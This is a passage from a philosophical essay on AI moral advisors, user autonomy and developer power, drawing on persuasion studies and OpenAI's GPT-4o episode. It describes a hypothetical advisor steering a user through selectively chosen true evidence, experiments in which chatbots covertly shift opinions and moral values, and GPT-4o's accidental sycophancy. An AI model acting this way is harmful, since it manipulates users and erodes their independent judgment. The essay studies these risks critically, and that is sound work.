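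The valve mainly addresses the worry about bad actors. For example, a company could not use a sealed advisor to push its partners' products. Whether the valve also removes the company's unexercised power depends on who can open it. Lang writes that his blueprint should rule out interference by third parties "if honored", and treats compliance as a separate problem. If the company merely promises to keep the valve shut, the user is like a slave whose master has promised to leave him alone. If the company cannot reopen the valve, and independent inspectors can confirm this, the user is protected even if the company later has bad intentions.

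Controlling what information the advisor receives doesn't limit its own power over the user, because it would steer her through what it tells her. An advisor could remake her wishes even if it had only ever taken information from her. Accepting information only from her would also prevent her sister from correcting the advisor if it had misread her.

Lang replies to Queloz's point about recall by arguing that strong evidence *should* be hard to resist. If thirty of your closest friends and relatives all said that your new view was out of character, or you found the same pattern in years of your own journals, he thinks you ought to take that seriously. He sees no reason to treat the advisor's evidence differently.

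He is right that a person isn't dominated just because good evidence persuades her, but the comparison fails because the advisor controls the evidence. Thirty friends form their opinions more or less separately, and you can question each of them. You can also read your own journal from beginning to end. The advisor, however, chooses its examples from a record that the user has probably never seen as a whole. Suppose that record contains 264 remarks about her sister, half affectionate and half exasperated. The advisor could quote the 132 affectionate remarks if she says she wants to move, or the 132 exasperated ones if she says she wants to stay, and win either argument without saying anything false. Some of the remarks may even be answers to questions that the advisor chose to ask.

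Lang's reply therefore justifies the influence of an honest advisor, but does not address its ability to choose which evidence to show. A designer could make the advisor's evidence more like a journal by giving the user the complete record and a separate program for searching it. She could then check whether the 132 remarks were typical, and being able to detect a misleading selection would improve her standing.

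Lang answers that an advisor's effect on someone's politics depends on the user. Someone who wants to detach herself from worldly concerns may treat oppression as a psychological obstacle, while a politically minded user could reason with her advisor about injustice. This is a fair reply to the charge that personalization always makes people less political, but it does little to help the hotel maid if she has never thought of her manager's power as a political matter. In his first paper, Lang hoped that self-examination would tend to weaken bad values, which might help Hill's wife too, but she may have examined her ideal and kept it.

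He doesn't accept Queloz's third constraint as a rule for the advisor. If the advisor pushed Shklar's beliefs on a user who didn't share them, it would no longer be personalized. That seems right, but there are other ways to help the maid. A law against arbitrary dismissal would protect her whatever her advisor said and whatever she aspired to.

Lang accepts that non-domination should take priority over fulfilling aspirations. He also supports letting the public contest an advisor's norms, though he has reservations about how much "democratic control" Queloz has in mind. These concessions answer the worry about unexercised power better than his other replies do, because someone who accepts them can't be satisfied with an advisor that merely behaves well. They may also count against his design. The more an advisor knows about a user, the better it can help her and the more easily it could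 steer her. If non-domination comes first, a designer may have to choose an advisor that knows less about her and gives somewhat worse advice.

### The case for advisors that aren't personal

In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Muriel Leuenberger prefers a less personal advisor for a different reason. The paper responds to Queloz's earlier *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). Queloz imagines choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. He may list every consideration on both sides and still not know what to do, because the options are what Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Neither is better, but they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin would be a mistake. He has to work out which considerations matter more to him. Queloz describes this as a discovery about himself that only he can make, so an AI's conclusion can at most be one input to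 his thinking.

According to Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger argues that the personal nature of deliberation favours generalist advisors over personalized ones, even though an advisor that knows the user well might seem better when the right answer depends on the person. The job offer shows how this could be true. A generalist advisor can explain what people usually gain and lose by moving away from their families, and leave the user to decide how much each thing matters to her. A personalized advisor can also tell her which she will care about more, but she needed to work that out for herself.

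Leuenberger warns in *AI can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation* that people who habitually rely on AI to tell them which political candidate they like may eventually forget how to work it out. This is a causal claim about losing a skill, so it applies to people who use an advisor in that way, not to everyone over whom an advisor has power.

Queloz agrees that his view counts against personalization, but thinks it implies limits on generalist advisors too. He doubts that truths about what matters form a harmonious system. If they don't, an AI can't reliably infer what a person should do from everything else it knows, whether about general ethics or about her past choices.

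Lang had already answered Queloz's complaint that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". He said the complaint applies only to advisors that dictate, whereas co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. But Lang's advisor still has to predict which answer will bring the user closer to her aspirational self. If the advisor shares that prediction when her options are on a par, she may adopt the prediction as her answer and never make the discovery Queloz describes.

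Leuenberger's argument is about deliberation, but her recommendation would also reduce the advisor's power over the user. A generalist advisor that kept no information about the user would resemble the weak advisor in the earlier example, because it wouldn't know enough to bring up her childhood or her sister's illness at a carefully chosen moment. This improves the user's standing because it limits what the advisor can do to her, instead of relying on the advisor to hold back. The advisor would still have some power over her, since some persuasion techniques work on almost everyone.

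The improvement also lasts only as long as the advisor lacks information about the user. Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* reports that several language models now retain information about users across conversations by default and build up a picture of what matters to them. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore become a personalized advisor without anyone deciding that it should.

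### A philosophy tutor instead of a nudge

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes an advisor that knows its user well but helps her by raising questions. He thinks modern life confronts people with more decisions than they can handle alone. If they refuse AI's help, they may become ineffective, but if they let it frame all their choices, they risk a kind of "autocomplete for life".

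Koralus is particularly critical of nudges, which change people's behaviour without changing their options. For example, an employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges by arguing in part that every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that people often make much the same choice however the options are worded, and that an accidental arrangement differs from one designed to produce a result. He worries more about personalized nudges because they are harder for the public to hold to account. If you see a warning about sugar and your neighbour doesn't, the two of you have no shared experience to complain about.

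Koralus models his alternative on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student faces the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to convert her. The student may never learn what the tutor thinks. Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it no matter which relevant questions she considered.

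Suppose someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after an hour's thought. One evening the ordering app shows her a large banner with the most popular dishes. She worries about missing out and orders something she wouldn't choose on reflection. The banner didn't remove any options, but it moved her from a choice that was in equilibrium to one that wasn't.

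Questions from outside can also change a person's mind while leaving her new view her own. Many students think that knowledge is justified true belief until someone asks about a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. A person who looks at it has a justified true belief about the time, but most students conclude that she doesn't know it. They reach this conclusion using their own judgment, whether the question came from a teacher, a book or an AI. By this standard, the user's wish to live near her sister is her own if she would still have it after considering the relevant questions about her career, her family and the new city, regardless of any power the advisor has but doesn't use.

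Koralus recognizes that questions can also be used to manipulate, since a sophist may look much like a philosopher, so he requires the system to aim at the user's equilibrium. This is again a requirement about how the system behaves, and the user can't see what her advisor is aiming at or which questions it has left out.

Another part of his proposal could help her notice. He wants advisors to draw on "inquiry complexes", which are structured sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks people should consider about a subject. They are meant to guide the advisor, but if they were public, people could also use them to check its advice. A friend could look up the usual questions about changing jobs and point out that the advisor had left out the ones about career prospects.

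Koralus goes further by requiring that users own their systems and keep control of how they work. Nobody should be able to change a system without permission or use it to put pressure on its owner, and it should be private enough to protect freedom of thought. He argues that the questioning itself preserves autonomy, and he adds these conditions to guard against "indirect threats to autonomy". Oshana would treat them as more central, because they determine who has power over the user. If effective, they would protect the user from companies and governments that might want to use her advisor against her.

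Owning the advisor would give the user less protection from the advisor itself. A landowner who never looks at the accounts may depend on his steward for everything, even though he can dismiss him at any time. Koralus also wants a marketplace of competing systems, which would let the user give her complete record to a second advisor from a different developer and ask what the first had left out. The second might have aims of its own, but it could still expose the first's attempts to steer her, unless the two shared the same bias or worked together.

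## People who take personal decisions to a chatbot

The case stipulates that the user's advisor has great power over what she wants, but we need evidence to tell whether real chatbots have such power. People do give chatbots the opportunity to influence them. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people who had talked to an AI for twenty minutes reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. But such reports don't show that the participants would have acted differently without the advice.

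*International AI Safety Report* (2026) reviews the wider evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. It divides autonomy into authenticity and agency (the ability and freedom to act on one's choices), and treats competence as supporting both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found major gaps in the evidence. Researchers do not agree on how to define autonomy in people's interactions with AI, have little access to real conversations, and have rarely followed users for long.

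### Records of ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from Anthropic's records for 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that do not reflect her own values, or acts against those values. They define values as lasting principles, not passing preferences, and hold that each person has to discover her own.

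A transcript seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations with the *potential* to disempower. They distinguished three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: the AI may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
- Value judgment distortion potential: she leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
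- Action distortion potential: she leaves decisions or actions that involve her values to the AI, for example by sending her partner messages it has written.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe value judgment distortion potential | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe action distortion potential | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
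| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Signs of actual value judgment distortion | None found |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Even a small share can be many conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000.

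Most signs of actual distortion came from what users wrote. Some had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This resembles the alienation in Christman's test, although these users disowned a message rather than a wish.

Finding no distorted value judgments is weak evidence that none occurred. The method can detect one only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values an AI had changed without their noticing would see nothing to complain about, much as Benson's student approves of her own beauty treatments.

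Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users showed signs of having judged or acted against their values, but this is partly because the classifier often recognised such cases by the user's regret.

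A thumbs up is a quick reaction to a whole conversation, not the reflective endorsement that procedural theorists have in mind. It could still affect how chatbots behave if developers train them to win approval. The researchers tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and found that selecting the highest-scoring answers neither reduced disempowering answers nor made them much more common. Among the rated conversations, those with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the chatbots, their users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

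Sharma and colleagues illustrate potential with the example of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their health. This sounds close to domination, since even good doctors have this power. But the ratings of conversations depend on what the user and the AI actually do, such as how much the user hands over to the AI, not on what the AI could do. The user who asked about salary and rents and then made up her own mind would probably get the lowest rating, even if the chatbot could easily have steered her. Low rates in these records therefore don't show that chatbots have little power over people.

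### Persuasion on request and in daily life

Researchers can test that power more directly by telling a chatbot to change people's minds and comparing the results with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

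The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under these limits, and the number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded. People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

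In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p over a neutral conversation, while the AI raised it by about 21p. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The chatbots in these experiments influenced people because researchers told them to. For an advisor that never steers its user, the results are evidence only of how much influence it could have, not of where the user's wishes came from. Even that evidence is limited, because the researchers paid people to sit through a conversation on a set topic.

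Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot and, after four weeks of normal use, randomly assigned 3,160 registered American voters to three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

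The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. People whose earlier conversations offered more opportunities heard over twice as many of its arguments as those with the fewest opportunities, but they were no more persuaded.

These results are reassuring about covert political campaigns, but less so about personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move for a job has raised the subject herself, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening or limit itself to a passing remark. Her situation is more like the single open conversation, except that she thinks she is getting advice, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

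Velez and colleagues also found some evidence that steering would not go entirely unnoticed. People who used the persuading chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A company has a reason for restraint if steering might lose it customers, but a user could not tell from such a small average difference that her own chatbot was steering her.

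### From opinions to values

A few recent experiments measured changes in moral judgments or values, which are closer to what a person cares about most than opinions on basic income are. Some also checked whether the changes lasted.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. Each group's judgements moved towards the principles of its chatbot. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but repetition alone cannot explain why the two groups changed in different ways. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some people may have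 remembered their earlier answers.

In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Without telling them, the researchers had one chatbot push for stricter or more lenient ratings, while another kept to neutral subjects. Participants found the two equally convincing and likeable. The ratings still differed two weeks later, but the comparison with the neutral chatbot only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The persuading chatbot also generally pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

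Chatbots can also shift people's priorities without being instructed to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested chatbots that were told to leave the recommendation to the participant and were given no values to promote. After a conversation of ten minutes or less, participants gave more weight to values with a personal focus than people who had seen AI material without interacting with it. This happened with three different language models.

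The table shows how long the effects in these experiments lasted. It also includes a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced view, and an earlier British experiment on political opinions from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The units differ between rows, so the table is useful mainly for comparing early and late effects within each row.

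| Experiment | What changed | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | Full effect | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Opinion of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
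| Lyu and colleagues | Rule-based morality, difference between groups | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Consequence-based morality, difference between groups | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immorality | 9% towards the chatbot's goal | 16% after two weeks, against 3% for the neutral chatbot |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Weight on personal values | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Weaker by the next task |

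A temporary change can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision while it lasts. Suppose a conversation about the job offer makes the user care a little less about her sister for half an hour, and she signs the contract during that time. Her priorities may be back to normal by the evening, but she has already committed to moving.

None of these experiments tested whether an advisor could change what people wanted for their own lives, such as which city to live in or whether to stay with a partner. The results make such influence plausible, but its size is still a guess.

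A measured change also doesn't show that the new value is inauthentic. Some of the people who talked to the rule-based chatbot may have heard a good argument for the first time and adopted it as their own. On Garnett's account, it also matters whether they would have endorsed what the chatbot was trying to do. The case for calling the change inauthentic is stronger in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, because the chatbot's direction depended on the person's initial rating, not on any view about which rating was right.

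### Whose advice people would take

People do not accept every piece of AI advice. *Tailored to you* cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted badly justified moral advice. The November 2026 experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated an advisor's reasons from its decision. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

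For example, a mother who puts family first might wonder whether to take a promotion that would leave less time for her children. The fully matching advisor would tell her to decline, because parents care for their children by being present. A second would also tell her to decline, but so that she stays free for a bigger offer later. The third would tell her to accept, because the extra money would help her care for her children.

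Participants modestly preferred the advisor that shared their reasons but not their decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the advisor that shared both and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. This preference weakened when they considered using the same advisors for new tasks. They also became more reluctant to use any advisor as its role grew, rejecting all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message, and 38% about who should act for them.

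The choices were hypothetical, so they show whom people would like to rely on, not how much they do. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what she would do, so they can't tell whether any advice changed her mind. The reluctance to let an AI act is sensible, but it gives little protection against being steered by an AI's advice, which most participants were willing to ask for.

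### Skill and self-trust

Relying on a chatbot can affect a person's autonomy by making her worse at deciding or less willing to trust her own decisions, even if the chatbot doesn't try to change her mind. Several philosophers regard self-trust as a condition of autonomy. Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that an autonomous person must have a broadly positive view of her own motives and competence and be willing to depend on them. Such a person can still trust others. McLeod also requires self-trust to be justified, while Benson's *Gaslight* example concerns a different kind of confidence, a sense of one's own worth.

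*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains how relying on AI can damage both competence and authenticity in a particular area of someone's life. It starts from the claim that AI systems give few signs of failure. A radiologist who sees a patient move during a scan knows that the image will be unreliable, but a chatbot's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones. Its users therefore find it hard to know when to think again, and rely on it too much or too little.

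Over time, people may also lose skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after AI support was introduced. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study of peer review in which students gave better feedback with an AI tool but did markedly worse once the researchers took it away. Doctors have also become less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI.

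That loss of confidence is a failure of self-trust if the doctor is as skilled as ever, because she then has no good reason to doubt herself. If her skill has declined too, her doubts are justified, and on McLeod's view she needs practice rather than reassurance. In either case, she may still have the sense of worth that concerns Benson, since she can doubt her ability to spot tumours and still feel entitled to decide whom to marry.

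The evidence on personal decisions is thinner. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked an AI whether to shower or eat first, and some who said they could not think for themselves. These people may have lost self-trust by using a chatbot, or they may have turned to one because they had little to begin with. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. In a survey of 666 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, those who used AI more rated their own critical thinking lower, but the survey can't show which came first either.

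Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits with who she is. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a biased AI assistant. The writers' own opinions moved towards the assistant's, yet only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it did not. This is a reason to worry about people whom an AI has influenced. The user of the honest advisor meets Buijsman and colleagues' condition because her values have not changed.

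Causal theories of relational autonomy can use these findings, which concern damage that relations with a chatbot actually do. But the damage does not depend on domination. A program that could only look up salaries and rents would have no ability to steer a user, but it might still weaken her judgment if she stopped comparing jobs for herself. And if she consulted an advisor only after thinking hard, her judgment might remain intact even if the advisor had great power over her.

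Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks where possible, so that people keep practising. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI each examined the scans independently, and patients went on to further tests if either found something suspicious. A chatbot user could do something similar by writing down what she wants and why before she opens the chat. This would keep her in the habit of deciding and give her a record to compare with her later views. The record might help her notice that she had changed her mind, but it wouldn't show whether that change was intended.

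## An assistant its maker can change at will

People who consult a chatbot also depend on the company behind it, which can retrain or replace the chatbot overnight. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the company accidentally made the model too flattering, undid the change, removed the model, restored it for paying customers and then retired it. Unlike the invented user of the AI advisor, these users were real, and OpenAI has published its own account of most of its decisions.

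### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked like an improvement had together weakened the main score that limited flattery.

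Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. It didn't announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

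OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August, when it released the model's successor, GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no notice period. When people opened old conversations, the new model answered. After a day of complaints, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said the company would decide how long to keep it based on how many people used it. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again and would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

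On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help its admirers had asked for. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could keep using it in customised chatbots until 3 April. The table compares the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4o with the periods its *Model Release Notes* set for two other models later that year.

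| Model removed from ChatGPT | Announced | Removal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

### Who had a say

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, though it did pay attention to its users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the April update, and a few of them tried it out. But a woman who gives a thumbs up to a kind reply about her divorce doesn't know that she may be making the chatbot more flattering to everyone else. Her rating is evidence of what people like, and the company decides how to use it. Users can therefore influence a system a good deal without having any control over it.

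In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the update, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour and said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the defaults. Someone discussing the statement on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, wrote, "There's no accountability." Just over three months later, the company removed GPT-4o without notice.

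The August protest is harder to judge because it worked. A kind master may also give way when his slave complains, so we have to ask what the users could have done if OpenAI had refused. They could have kept complaining or cancelled their subscriptions, but they couldn't have overruled the company. The final removal comes close to testing this. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was still raising concerns in February. This time the company went ahead.

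One could reply that OpenAI probably restored GPT-4o in August because it feared losing customers, not out of kindness, and that this fear is the kind of external check Pettit asks for. But it protects people only while enough of them pay and want the same thing. A user who loved GPT-4o had thousands of allies in August. By February she was one of the 0.1%, and her wish counted for less although it was just as strong. (The figure is an imperfect measure of demand, because OpenAI had given the model back only to paying users.) Fear of losing customers is a particularly poor check on flattery, because many customers like it.

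Still, a company that stops making a product does not normally dominate anyone. If a bakery drops its rye bread, its customers may be annoyed, but they don't lose any of the basic liberties Pettit describes. Some of the complaints about GPT-4o probably expressed this kind of annoyance. Others came from people who relied on the model for their work or peace of mind.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts that 381 accounts published on X under the campaign's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts described depending on the model as a tool, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression.

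Lai also found that some people objected to having no say in the matter. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to rights or consent (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to refer to grief or friendship. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% referred to rights. These are small numbers from a self-selected group, and people who use words like "forced" may be more inclined to write about rights anyway. But they suggest that people can resent a company's power over a model as well as the loss of the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the campaign, found that users also discussed how much power a provider should have over such changes.

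One of the posts Lai quotes compares OpenAI to "a tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate. Kolodny thinks the slave's real complaint is about inferiority, and he could cite this example in support, because the people who ran the system had made their power obvious.

OpenAI can also use its power for people's own good. Shortly before it released GPT-5, it announced that ChatGPT shouldn't answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help people think them through. Koralus would probably approve. But Willison reports a comment by Professor Casey Fiesler that the change was ethically complicated, and adds that people who already relied on the chatbot for such advice could feel a loss when it suddenly stopped. OpenAI chose these terms for its users, unlike in Pettit's example, where the drinker himself chose the terms on which his friend keeps the key to the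 alcohol cabinet.

### Maas on the power of developers

In *Machine learning and power relations*, the philosopher Jonne Maas (2022) explains how a company can gain power over people it has never met. Maas starts from Cristiano Castelfranchi's account of dependence. If one person needs another's action or resources to reach a goal, the other has the power to let her reach it. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, an applicant depends on the bank and also on the managers who commissioned the algorithm and the programmers who wrote it.

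Each of these people may have very little influence on the result. Maas replies that we should consider everyone who shapes the system as a group, and that for some purposes the company is the relevant agent. In the case of the April update, for example, some people at OpenAI adjusted the training, others tested the model and had doubts, and the company decided to release it. Pettit also counts companies as agents, so OpenAI could dominate its users even if none of its employees could do so alone.

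For Maas, domination requires power that is both superior and unaccountable. It increases with how much a person depends on whoever holds the power and how far that power reaches, and decreases with her opportunities to hold them accountable. Dependence alone is therefore not enough for domination. Patients depend on surgeons, but a hospital or a court can hold a surgeon to account.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral dissertation, names three routes by which AI developers come to dominate the people their systems affect:

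1. The distribution of decision-making power: those who develop and deploy a system make decisions that affect everyone else.
2. The technical limits of AI: people often can't tell how a system reached its result, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.
3. Underlying social structures: these strengthen the developers and make it harder for other people to challenge their decisions.

Maas writes mainly about AI in services such as healthcare and public administration, where people may have no alternative. People choose to use ChatGPT, so most depend on it less. But the same three factors are present to some extent. OpenAI decided what to release and when, could only provisionally explain why the April update had gone wrong, and owned the model that its users wanted to keep.

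The second route is less convincing as a source of domination than the other two. OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic by accident. If it had fully understood its own training methods, it could have given the model whatever character it liked. This ignorance makes a company more dangerous and harder to blame, but it also reduces the company's ability to interfere at will. Similarly, a driver with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians without dominating them. Technical limits are more relevant to domination when a company knows what it wants a system to do and can hide that aim because the system is hard to understand.

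Explanations do not remove the power either. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) imagines a dictator who tells his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. They know more about what to expect, but they still can't make him serve their interests. OpenAI's account of the April update is frank and helps outsiders criticise the company, but it didn't give users any power to stop the next update.

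### Power over what people think

In the 2024 paper, Maas takes interference to mean coercion and the imposition of negative social constraints. This definition covers an applicant who can't get a loan, but it doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that makes a bad plan seem brilliant. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies republican liberty to influence on thought. He discusses social media and digital advertising, where algorithms select what each person sees. He argues that these algorithms and the companies behind them have the power to shape people's beliefs and feelings without being accountable to those people, and that this power makes people less free even if no one uses it.

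Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise. He compares the man to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. But Hamilton says that interference is unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so he excuses a passenger who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat on the train. The case of the advertisements seems closer to the passenger's than to the master's, since nobody is trying to ruin the proposal.

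A better example is the research on Facebook that Hamilton cites, in which researchers deliberately made people's news feeds more positive or more negative to find out how this would affect them. People then expressed more of the corresponding emotion in their own posts.

Hamilton accepts that recent research dispels some fears about the harm social media algorithms do, but holds that the algorithms' potential to influence people still compromises liberty. That is true only if an algorithm's owner could change at least some people's minds by adjusting it. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and Velez and their colleagues suggest that chatbots can influence people, at least in conversations about a set topic.

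Maas's account fits the removal of GPT-4o in August, when people lost something they relied on. Hamilton's fits the April update better, because that update changed the advice itself. By his standard, OpenAI did not unjustly interfere with anyone's choices in April, since it didn't mean to make the model flatter users. But the update showed that within two days, and without an announcement, the company could change a chatbot that 500 million people used each week.

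People noticed the April update partly because the flattery was so crude. If a company instead made its advisor slightly more favourable to taking new jobs than to staying in old ones, each user would see only a few sensible remarks about promotion, and probably no one would start a campaign. A successful protest against an obvious change is therefore little evidence that users could resist one they don't notice.

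### Whose wish it was to keep GPT-4o

Some people doubted that the wish to keep GPT-4o was entirely the users' own. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. There is some support for this, because OpenAI used people's approval in training. If someone grew fond of GPT-4o because of its agreeable answers, the company's decisions helped produce her wish to keep it.

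This is a reason to examine the wish, because the influence actually took place. On Christman's test, the answer would vary from person to person. A user who learned how the training worked might feel duped and lose interest in the model. Another might not mind, reasoning that her friends are also nice to her partly because they want her to like them. One Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments on the change, wrote that the old model had felt "like a friend of my heart". Her comment doesn't show how she would react to learning about the training.

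OpenAI's power to remove GPT-4o does not explain why people grew attached to it. The company had that power for the fifteen months before August 2025, while those attachments were forming, but most of these users probably never thought about it.

A company would be in a poor position to dismiss a protest by saying that its own product caused people's attachment, because it would be using its past influence over its customers as a reason to ignore them now. OpenAI instead cited low use and better replacements as its reasons for the final removal, and people could at least dispute those without first proving that their wishes were real.

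### Whether users can leave

Nobody has to use ChatGPT. Google, Anthropic and other companies offer rival chatbots, and one of the posts Lai collected reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", Google's chatbot. If leaving is easy, a company that treats people badly will lose them, and it has power over each of them only as long as they choose to stay.

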